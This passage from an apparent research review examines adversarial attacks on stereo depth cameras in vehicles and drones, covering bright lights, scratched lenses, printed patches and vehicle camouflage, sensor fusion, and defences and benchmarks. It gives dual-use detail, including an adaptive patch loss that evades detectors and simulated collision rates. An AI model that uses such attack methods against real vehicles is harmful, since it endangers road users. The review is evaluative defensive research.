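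A drone's software, like a car's, can override the person in control when it detects an obstacle, but the comparison is otherwise weak. The drone flew at 1 m/s in the weather tests and could hover safely after stopping. A car at 20 m/s covers 15 m in 0.75 s, so lights with a 15 m range would have little time to affect it, although a car in a car park moves more like the drone. Zhou and colleagues also found that the attack could fail when the surroundings were brighter than 4,000 lux, and direct sunlight is many times brighter. Many cars also have sensors that the drone lacked.

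Damage to a lens can also produce a false obstacle. In *Scratched Lenses, Shifted Depth*, He, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) scratched the optics in front of only one camera of a commercial stereo pair. A bright light turned the scratch into a streak across the image. Within the streak, the device reported a surface 21 m away as being about 2 m away. Earlier studies had shown that coarse marks on a lens can fool classifiers and object detectors, and this result extends the finding to stereo. However, it comes from one case study, and He and colleagues did not test cameras behind a windscreen, where curved glass and coatings may change the streak.

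### Which cars use stereo cameras

The clearest production example is Subaru's EyeSight, a driver-assistance system that can brake for obstacles while the driver remains responsible. The 2026 Forester has two forward-facing stereo cameras at the top of the windscreen, according to *New Year, New Tech*, a guide from the dealer Subaru of Ontario. EyeSight uses up to three cameras, depending on the model and year, according to Subaru's Canadian website. The third is a wide-angle camera, according to CarExpert, an Australian car website.

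EyeSight began with stereo cameras alone. The generation introduced with the new Levorg added a front radar (MarkLines, *Subaru's new-generation EyeSight*, 2021). CarExpert reports that EyeSight X, a more advanced version sold in Japan, combines the stereo camera with four radars in the front and rear bumpers. None of these descriptions mentions lidar.

Fudzilla, a technology news site, reported that the Levorg's processor turns stereo images into clouds of 3D points, the second step of the chain described above. This processing may make little use of neural networks so far, since Subaru (2024) plans to combine the stereo camera with AI in the next generation of EyeSight, due in the second half of the 2020s. If the current system uses conventional matching, attacks computed on PSMNet or RAFT-Stereo are weak evidence of its vulnerability. Repeated patterns are still relevant because they cause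 errors in conventional matching too.

There is less evidence that self-driving vehicles use stereo matching. Zhao and colleagues write that autonomous driving increasingly uses it, and they mention Baidu, Waymo and Mobileye, but they cite only the companies' home pages. Mobileye describes systems that range from a single front camera to cameras all around the vehicle. Cameras with partly overlapping views can help measure distance, but they are not the rectified pairs that the published attacks target.

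### Would other sensors prevent harm?

Wong and colleagues end *Stereopagnosia* by saying that their perturbations "cannot (and should not) cause harm outside of the academic setting". They argue that an autonomous vehicle generally has range sensors as well as cameras, so it can still measure distances when the disparity map is wrong. They also argue that the perturbations are slow to compute, but this objection does not apply to universal patterns or printed patches.

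However, not every vehicle has range sensors. Lopez Pellicer and colleagues note that Tesla deliberately leaves lidar and radar out of its driver-assistance systems and relies on several cameras. Cameras are the preferred sensor on many autonomous vehicles, according to *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks on vehicle perception. Wong and colleagues' argument fails for a camera-only car, although attacks on stereo pairs do not necessarily work on Tesla's cameras.

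A second sensor helps only if the software handles disagreements between the sensors well. Suppose the stereo camera shows a clear road but the lidar detects an obstacle. A car that brakes when either sensor detects an obstacle is safe from an attack that hides one from the camera, but an attacker can make it brake for nothing by fooling either sensor. If the car brakes only when both sensors detect an obstacle, fooling one sensor can't cause false braking but can hide a real obstacle. Zhou and colleagues expect carmakers to choose caution, so a false obstacle could cause braking even if other sensors disagree.

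Many recent systems merge camera and lidar features inside one network instead of comparing two separate answers, so a fault in either sensor's data can contaminate the result. *Fusion is Not Enough* (Cheng, Choi and colleagues, 2023; not the group that designed the census network) showed this on six camera-lidar networks for 3D object detection by changing only the camera images. A patch on the target object lowered its average detection score from 0.728 to 0.156 across these six networks and one camera-only network.

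On two of the fusion networks, a patch on the road or elsewhere in the background hid nearby objects. It cut mean average precision, a summary of detection quality, from 0.824 to 0.353. Lidar had measured those objects correctly, and detectors that use lidar alone are normally far more accurate than camera-only ones, so the cars would probably have done better without their cameras. The attacks targeted image features rather than disparity, so they show a weakness in fusion but not how a car that combines stereo depth with lidar would behave.

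Radar, which accompanies the stereo camera in some Subarus, has a similar problem. *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) tested eight kinds of image perturbation on five fusion designs, for object detection and depth estimation. Even moderate perturbations severely reduced performance on both tasks. The study attributes this partly to designs that rely mainly on the camera and limit the influence of radar readings classed as unreliable. It recommends that systems weight each sensor by an estimate of its current reliability.

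An attacker can also target the other sensors. *Safety in Embodied AI* (2026), a survey, describes 3D-printed objects that fool cameras and lidar together, false laser signals that defeated all eight perception algorithms tested, and a single object designed to fool camera, lidar and radar at once. In one test, Zhou and colleagues' light attack defeated both stereo matching and the infrared pattern that the RealSense camera projects to support it. The false obstacle remained when they switched the pattern on, and they suspect that their bright lights washed the pattern out. They did not test the attack against lidar or radar, and they accept that either might defeat it.

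Tsai and colleagues provide some evidence that a second sensor helps. They gave a small indoor test car a depth camera and a lidar that scans a single plane. When the two sensors' distances differ by more than a set amount, the software blends in a corrected distance based on recent readings. It uses the lidar mainly to trigger this correction, because the lidar readings were sparse and had nearly twice the error of the corrected distances in the hardest test.

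The car stopped in time at a stop sign in all 30 runs without an attack, in 5 of 30 under attack, and in 24 of 30 with both the attack and the correction. The attack hid the sign from an object detector but did not disturb stereo matching. It worked when the patch covered at least 90% of the sign and failed at 60%, so a blank sheet might have worked as well. The experiment shows that a car can cope with temporarily losing a distance reading. It is weaker evidence that a car can cope with a reading that is wrong but plausible.

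On balance, a second range sensor makes serious harm less likely, especially if the software compares the sensors' independent distance estimates before merging them. But Wong and colleagues claim too much when they assure readers that a corrupted disparity map will not make the system fail.

### Driving tests and real incidents

In a closed-loop test, the car's decisions change what its cameras see next, so errors can grow or be corrected. Most stereo attacks have not been tested this way. For example, Liu and colleagues drove a simulated car towards their patches but measured only the disparity error.

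The nearest thing to a closed-loop stereo test is Zhao and colleagues' experiment with Apollo, Baidu's open-source driving software. They placed a camouflaged vehicle ahead of a simulated self-driving car and fed the perception results into Apollo's planner. These are the shares of runs that ended in a collision:

| Stereo network | Ordinary paint | Flat patch | Cheng and colleagues' earlier attack | Camouflage |
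|---|---|---|---|---|
| PSMNet | 0% | 13% | 4% | 74% |
| GANet | 0% | 12% | 12% | 69% |
| RAFT-Stereo | 0% | 7% | 5% | 62% |
| CREStereo | 0% | 15% | 17% | 70% |
| AnyStereo | 0% | 15% | 9% | 76% |

The self-driving car slowed down and changed lane when the vehicle ahead had ordinary paint, but kept its speed and lane and drove into the vehicle when it was camouflaged. The middle columns show that a large depth error often does no harm. With the flat patch, half or more of the vehicle blended into its background by Zhao and colleagues' measure, but the car still avoided it in at least 85% of runs, apparently because the planner needs to detect only part of an obstacle to react.

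Zhao and colleagues don't give the number of runs or the car's speed in this experiment. In the illustrated run with ordinary paint, the car changes lanes only 10 m from the other vehicle, which suggests slow driving. They combined the outputs of separate perception systems before planning but don't say which sensors they used, so the collisions can't show that the attack defeats lidar. It is also unclear whether the simulator produced new stereo images after every decision.

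*Optical Lens Attack on Monocular Depth Estimation for Autonomous Driving* (2024), which studies single-camera depth, describes a closed-loop test in the CARLA simulator in which a car that normally stopped behind a fire truck braked too late and hit the vehicle ahead. The researchers changed the depth values directly to imitate the effect of a lens in front of the camera. The result therefore shows how a wrong depth affects the rest of the system, and it would apply equally to a wrong depth from stereo.

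All of these crashes happened in simulation, and the drone's sudden stops were staged. Neither Zhao and colleagues nor Zhou and colleagues cite an attack on a stereo camera in real traffic. Such an attack might be hard to recognise, because a car's records can look the same whether a deliberate pattern or a fence caused the false obstacle.

### What the standards ask

Three vehicle standards cover different parts of this problem. ISO 26262 covers hazards from faulty electronics. ISO 21448 covers hazards that arise when nothing is broken but a sensor or algorithm reaches its limits, such as when glare or a repetitive fence causes depth errors. It excludes deliberate attacks, which fall under ISO/SAE 21434, the cybersecurity engineering standard for road vehicles. ISO/SAE 21434 requires manufacturers to identify threats, rate the risks and decide how to treat them.

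UN Regulation No. 155, which the European Union and Japan apply, requires manufacturers to have a cybersecurity management system before their new vehicle types can be approved. Its example threats include manipulating the information a sensor collects, such as by holding a magnet against a gearbox sensor. A manufacturer could reasonably treat a printed pattern in front of a camera as the same kind of threat.

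The regulation and ISO/SAE 21434 mainly govern how manufacturers manage risk. They set no maximum disparity error under attack and require no tests with patches, camouflage or bright lights. An attacker who paints another vehicle never touches the car that crashes, so this attack is also hard to fit under rules written for a car's own electronics.

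## Input filtering, patch detection and robustness benchmarks

A carmaker that buys a finished stereo network may be unable to retrain or redesign it, but can still defend it by changing the input images or checking the output disparities. Researchers developed most of these defences for image classifiers, and very few have tried them on stereo.

### Cleaning the images

Blurring and JPEG compression can weaken a noise-like perturbation by discarding fine detail, but blurring increased the error when Wong and colleagues tried it. Nobody appears to have published a test of JPEG compression as a defence for stereo.

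Generative purification usually relies on a diffusion model, a network that has learned to turn noise into realistic images. The defence adds enough random noise to mask the adversarial perturbation, and the model then removes all the noise step by step, ideally leaving a natural image of the same scene. No one seems to have tested this method on stereo depth estimation, and it may not carry over well from classification.

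*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports that purification rarely restores the original response and mostly smooths the perturbation into a weaker one. Blur and JPEG compression left clean images largely intact, but diffusion purifiers made structured changes to them. A classifier can still recognise a car whose outline has shifted slightly, but stereo matching depends on the outline being in corresponding places in both images. A model that cleans the two images separately, with different random noise, could well introduce different details into each. Diffusion is also slow, and *Keep It Real* (2025) identifies the amount of computation it requires as a major drawback.

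Printed patterns pose a different problem. Bold stripes on a board look natural, so a purifier has little reason to remove them.

To defend a single-camera depth network, *Analysis of Deep Networks for Monocular Depth Estimation Through Adversarial Attacks* (2019) trains a second network to find the pixels that matter for depth and masks the rest, leaving the depth network unchanged. Masking suits stereo less well, because the network cannot match masked pixels. He et al. tried flare removal, denoising and contrast enhancement against their scratched lens covers, also on a single-camera network. Two of the defences they tested reduced the false depth shifts but did not eliminate them, and added considerable processing.

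### Finding and removing patches

A detect-and-remove defence looks for a suspicious region and paints over it. The closest evidence for stereo comes from optical flow, the apparent motion of each pixel between two video frames. Like a stereo network, an optical-flow network matches points between two images, but it searches in every direction instead of along one row. *Detection Defenses* (Scheurer, Schmalfuss et al., 2023) tested two detect-and-remove defences on seven optical-flow networks.

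Both defences look for abrupt changes in brightness, which adversarial patches tend to contain. They divide the image into overlapping blocks of 16 by 16 pixels, add up the brightness gradients in each block, and mark every pixel of a block whose total exceeds a threshold. Local gradient smoothing (LGS) then darkens the marked pixels:

$$I' = \big(1 - \mathrm{clip}_{[0,1]}(15\,\bar G \cdot M)\big)\cdot I$$

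Here M is 1 for marked pixels and 0 elsewhere, and $\bar G$ is the gradient scaled so that its maximum in the image is 1. A marked pixel turns completely black if its gradient is at least a fifteenth of that maximum. The other defence, inpainting with Laplacian prior (ILP), uses second derivatives, checks the marked pixels again and fills them with colours from their surroundings.

Scheurer and colleagues optimised patches 100 pixels across on KITTI recordings and tested them on KITTI 2015. For the adaptive versions they had to get past two obstacles. Thresholds and clipping block the gradient, so they replaced these steps with simple stand-ins when computing gradients, a technique known as BPDA (backward pass differentiable approximation). They also had to keep the detector from noticing the patch P, so they added a penalty for sharp contrasts within it:

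$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{flow} + \alpha\,\|\nabla P\|$$

Minimising the first term reverses the direction of the estimated motion. These are the results for three of the networks, including RAFT, the optical-flow design on which RAFT-Stereo is based:

| Average error or change, in pixels | FlowNetC | PWCNet | RAFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error on clean images, no defence | 15.42 | 13.26 | 0.63 |
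| Error on clean images, LGS | 16.70 | 14.61 | 1.42 |
| Error on clean images, ILP | 16.46 | 14.52 | 1.36 |
| Change under ordinary patch, no defence | 73.74 | 2.17 | 0.33 |
| Change under ordinary patch, LGS | 3.75 | 3.34 | 1.45 |
| Change under adaptive patch, LGS | 23.36 | 4.13 | 1.46 |
| Change under ordinary patch, ILP | 4.66 | 3.29 | 1.43 |
| Change under adaptive patch, ILP | 55.26 | 4.25 | 1.49 |

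On FlowNetC, an old and unusually fragile network, both defences appear to work very well, but only when the attacker does not adapt to them. An adaptive patch undoes most of ILP's protection. On the other six networks, the defences worsen the scores under attack, even against ordinary patches.

The "change" rows measure how far the patch moves the defended network's output from its own output on the clean image, outside the patch. They don't measure error against the true motion. Both defences damage detail all over a clean image. When a patch has very strong contrasts, the filter acts on the patch instead of the rest of the image, where the motion estimates can then improve. The score counts this improvement as harm. Scheurer and colleagues confirmed the effect with a plain checkerboard, which barely affected undefended RAFT (0.19 pixels) but scored 1.45 with LGS. The doubling of RAFT's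 error on clean images is a better reason to reject these defences than the scores under attack.

Neither defence seems to have been tested on stereo in published work. Both would probably detect the printed patterns of 2025, which have strong edges, but would probably also mistake many fences and hedges for attacks. An attacker could soften the edges, but this might weaken the attack, since Liu and colleagues found that sharp edges made their patterns more effective.

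In stereo depth estimation, removing an adversarial pattern is riskier than detecting it, because the pattern sits on a solid object. Filling in a patterned board with the colours of the surrounding road would help to hide the board. If the pattern covers a whole car, as in the camouflage of Zhao and colleagues, a defence that correctly detects the pattern and fills it in could erase the car from the image. It would be safer to mark the region's depth as unknown and treat it as a possible obstacle.

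### Checking one disparity map against the other

Stereo offers a check that a single image does not. Software can estimate one disparity map for the left image and another for the right, then test whether they agree:

$$\big|D_L(x,y) - D_R\big(x - D_L(x,y),\,y\big)\big| \le \tau$$

where τ is the tolerance, often about a pixel. If the left map gives a disparity of 20 at column 600, the right map should also give 20 at column 580. *A Survey on Deep Learning Techniques for Stereo-based Depth Estimation* (2020) lists this among the most common ways to judge confidence in a disparity. Mirroring and swapping the two images makes an ordinary network produce the right map, at twice the computing cost.

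There appear to be no tests of the left-right consistency check against adversarial attacks on stereo. It should catch many errors from attacks that target only the left map, because these attacks are not optimised to produce a matching error in the right map. However, an adaptive attacker would include both maps in the loss.

Repeated tiles could pass the check without any such effort. Suppose a board has five tiles across, and the network matches each of the first four tiles in the left image to the next tile along in the right image. If it makes the same error when it starts from the right image, it finds the same wrong pairs, and four of the five tiles pass. The check also fails at ordinary occlusions, so a car can't treat every failure as an attack.

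### Averaging and certified bounds

Randomised smoothing combines a network's answers on many noisy copies of an image. In *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019) proved that, for classifiers, if one label wins by a large enough margin among the noisy copies, no perturbation below a certain size can change the winning label. They measured size as the square root of the sum of all squared changes, rather than as the largest single change.

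*Scalable Certified Segmentation via Randomized Smoothing* (2021) extends certification to networks that label every pixel. Disparity is a number, not a label, so a closer relative is median smoothing, which other researchers developed for object detectors. Applied to one pixel's disparity, it would give

$$q_{\Phi(-r/\sigma)}(x) \;\le\; \mathrm{median}(x+v) \;\le\; q_{\Phi(r/\sigma)}(x) \qquad \text{for every } \|v\|_2 \le r$$

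where σ is the strength of the noise, Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, and $q_p(x)$ is the disparity below which a share p of the noisy estimates fall. When r equals σ, the attacked median must lie between the 16th and 84th percentiles of the estimates for the clean images.

Nobody appears to have published such a bound for stereo, and it would probably be hard to make one useful. Wong and colleagues' smallest budget was 0.002. Changing all 983,040 colour values of their reduced image pairs by that much gives a total size of about 2. Even with noise as strong as σ = 0.25, or 64 brightness levels, r/σ is 8, and the bound covers practically the whole range of disparities. A visible patch can also have a large total size. Classifiers have separate certificates against patches, but Scheurer and colleagues note that these often bring smaller gains in robustness.

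Lao and colleagues did test randomised smoothing on stereo, but as an ordinary defence without a certificate. They compared it with their own averaging over shifted copies. Each cell gives PSMNet's mean error and D1 error under an iterated attack:

| Budget ε | No defence | Randomised smoothing | Shifted copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.002 | 6.83 px, 39% | 2.69 px, 25% | 3.76 px, 28% |
| 0.005 | 63.97 px, 85% | 11.06 px, 70% | 17.98 px, 71% |
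| 0.01 | 131.66 px, 99% | 62.59 px, 95% | 44.77 px, 89% |
| 0.02 | 161.70 px, 100% | 149.00 px, 100% | 77.59 px, 96% |

Random noise works better than shifting against weak attacks but worse against strong ones. A third method, smoothing the features, made almost no difference. None of them makes the disparities fit for driving when the attack has a budget of 0.005 or more. Lao and colleagues do not report the defended network's error on clean stereo images, although their method slightly improved clean accuracy in classification.

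### Attacks that take the defence into account

Attackers can adapt to a defence once it is in place, and *Keep It Real* notes that defences tested without tailored attacks have often turned out weaker than they first appeared. Diffusion purification is a recent example. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) describes later evaluations that found the method's robustness had been overestimated, and *ADBM* (2024) judged that even the earlier adaptive tests of DiffPure, a well-known version of the method, were insufficient.

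An adaptive attack can fail because it is badly designed. BPDA often treats a filter as if it left the image unchanged, which is nearly true of JPEG compression but not of a diffusion model. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* gives this as the reason this approximation fails on diffusion purifiers. Such a failure does not show that the defence is robust, because a better attack may still succeed.

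Lao and colleagues ran adaptive attacks on their method only for other tasks. On a small-image classification benchmark, averaging raised accuracy under a 100-step attack from 46.37% to 55.17%. An attacker who accounted for every shifted copy reduced it to 52.39%, removing about a third of the gain. They report that an adaptive attack on one small image needs 10.6 GB of memory, while running the network normally needs 0.35 GB. This memory requirement is a weak barrier, because an attacker can process the copies one at a time and has no deadline when preparing a printed patch.

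A full test of a stereo defence would start with the defended network's error on clean images, at one-pixel and three-pixel error thresholds. It would state the attack's perturbation budget and number of steps, and add steps until the error stopped rising. The attacker would recompute the perturbation through the whole defended system, averaging over any randomness in it. The test scenes would be new to both the network and the people who tuned the defence, because the defence's thresholds can also overfit.

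Scheurer and colleagues add that researchers should test the defended component itself. An earlier study had judged LGS and ILP by how well a larger system recognised human actions, with FlowNetC estimating motion, and this concealed the harm these defences do to better networks. For a car, testing the component means reporting the stereo network's disparity errors as well as collisions.

### DispBench and newer benchmarks

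Shared benchmarks make such tests easier to repeat. DispBench, which Agnihotri and colleagues released in May 2025, includes adversarial attacks and 15 kinds of ordinary image corruption, covering noise, blur, weather and digital damage, with each corruption applied at five strengths. Its main measure is average disparity error. The first results cover the convolutional networks GWCNet and CFNet and the transformers STTR and STTR-light.

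On the synthetic FlyingThings3D scenes, noise raised average errors from under 10 pixels to as much as 100. The transformers were more accurate on clean images but did worse than the older networks in simulated snow, frost and fog. Only GWCNet and STTR had suitable published weights for KITTI, and STTR did worse under every corruption. Agnihotri and colleagues give the KITTI attack results, for a budget of 8 brightness levels, only as a chart in the appendix.

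They found no correlation between a network's errors on corrupted synthetic images and on corrupted KITTI images. They conclude that corruptions of synthetic data do not predict real ones, and that simulators such as CARLA are unsuitable for this. To link corrupted KITTI images to real conditions, they rely on an image segmentation study in which results on artificially corrupted street photographs closely tracked results in real bad weather.

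This evidence is limited for such a broad conclusion. It comes from two network designs, whose weights differed between the two datasets, so fine-tuning on KITTI may explain some of the mismatch. It also concerns corruptions rather than attacks. Still, it is a reason to be cautious about the CARLA results for patches and camouflage.

*RobustSpring* (Oei, Schmalfuss and colleagues, 2025) reports a more hopeful result. It applies 20 corruptions to high-resolution synthetic scenes and renders rain, snow and fog in three dimensions, so that the two cameras see them from different positions. For most optical-flow networks, relative robustness to noise on these scenes matched that on the noisiest tenth of KITTI's images. The paper does not repeat this comparison for stereo.

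Their stereo results cover RAFT-Stereo, ACVNet, LEAStereo and GANet, and no network was best in every test. Noise changed the disparities of LEAStereo, trained on synthetic scenes, by 77 to 85 pixels on average and those of RAFT-Stereo by only 14 to 21. Rain changed RAFT-Stereo's by 79 pixels and LEAStereo's by 22. Like the optical-flow scores above, these figures measure change in the output, so a network that always produced the same disparities would score perfectly.

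RobustSpring contains no adversarial attacks. Liu and colleagues' comparison of nine recent networks, including MonSter and Mocha, is the closest to an attack benchmark for such networks, but it covers only patch attacks. Agnihotri and colleagues plan to connect DispBench to OpenStereo, a toolkit that supports newer designs. No public benchmark yet seems to report how FoundationStereo, MonSter++ or WAFT-Stereo perform under attack.
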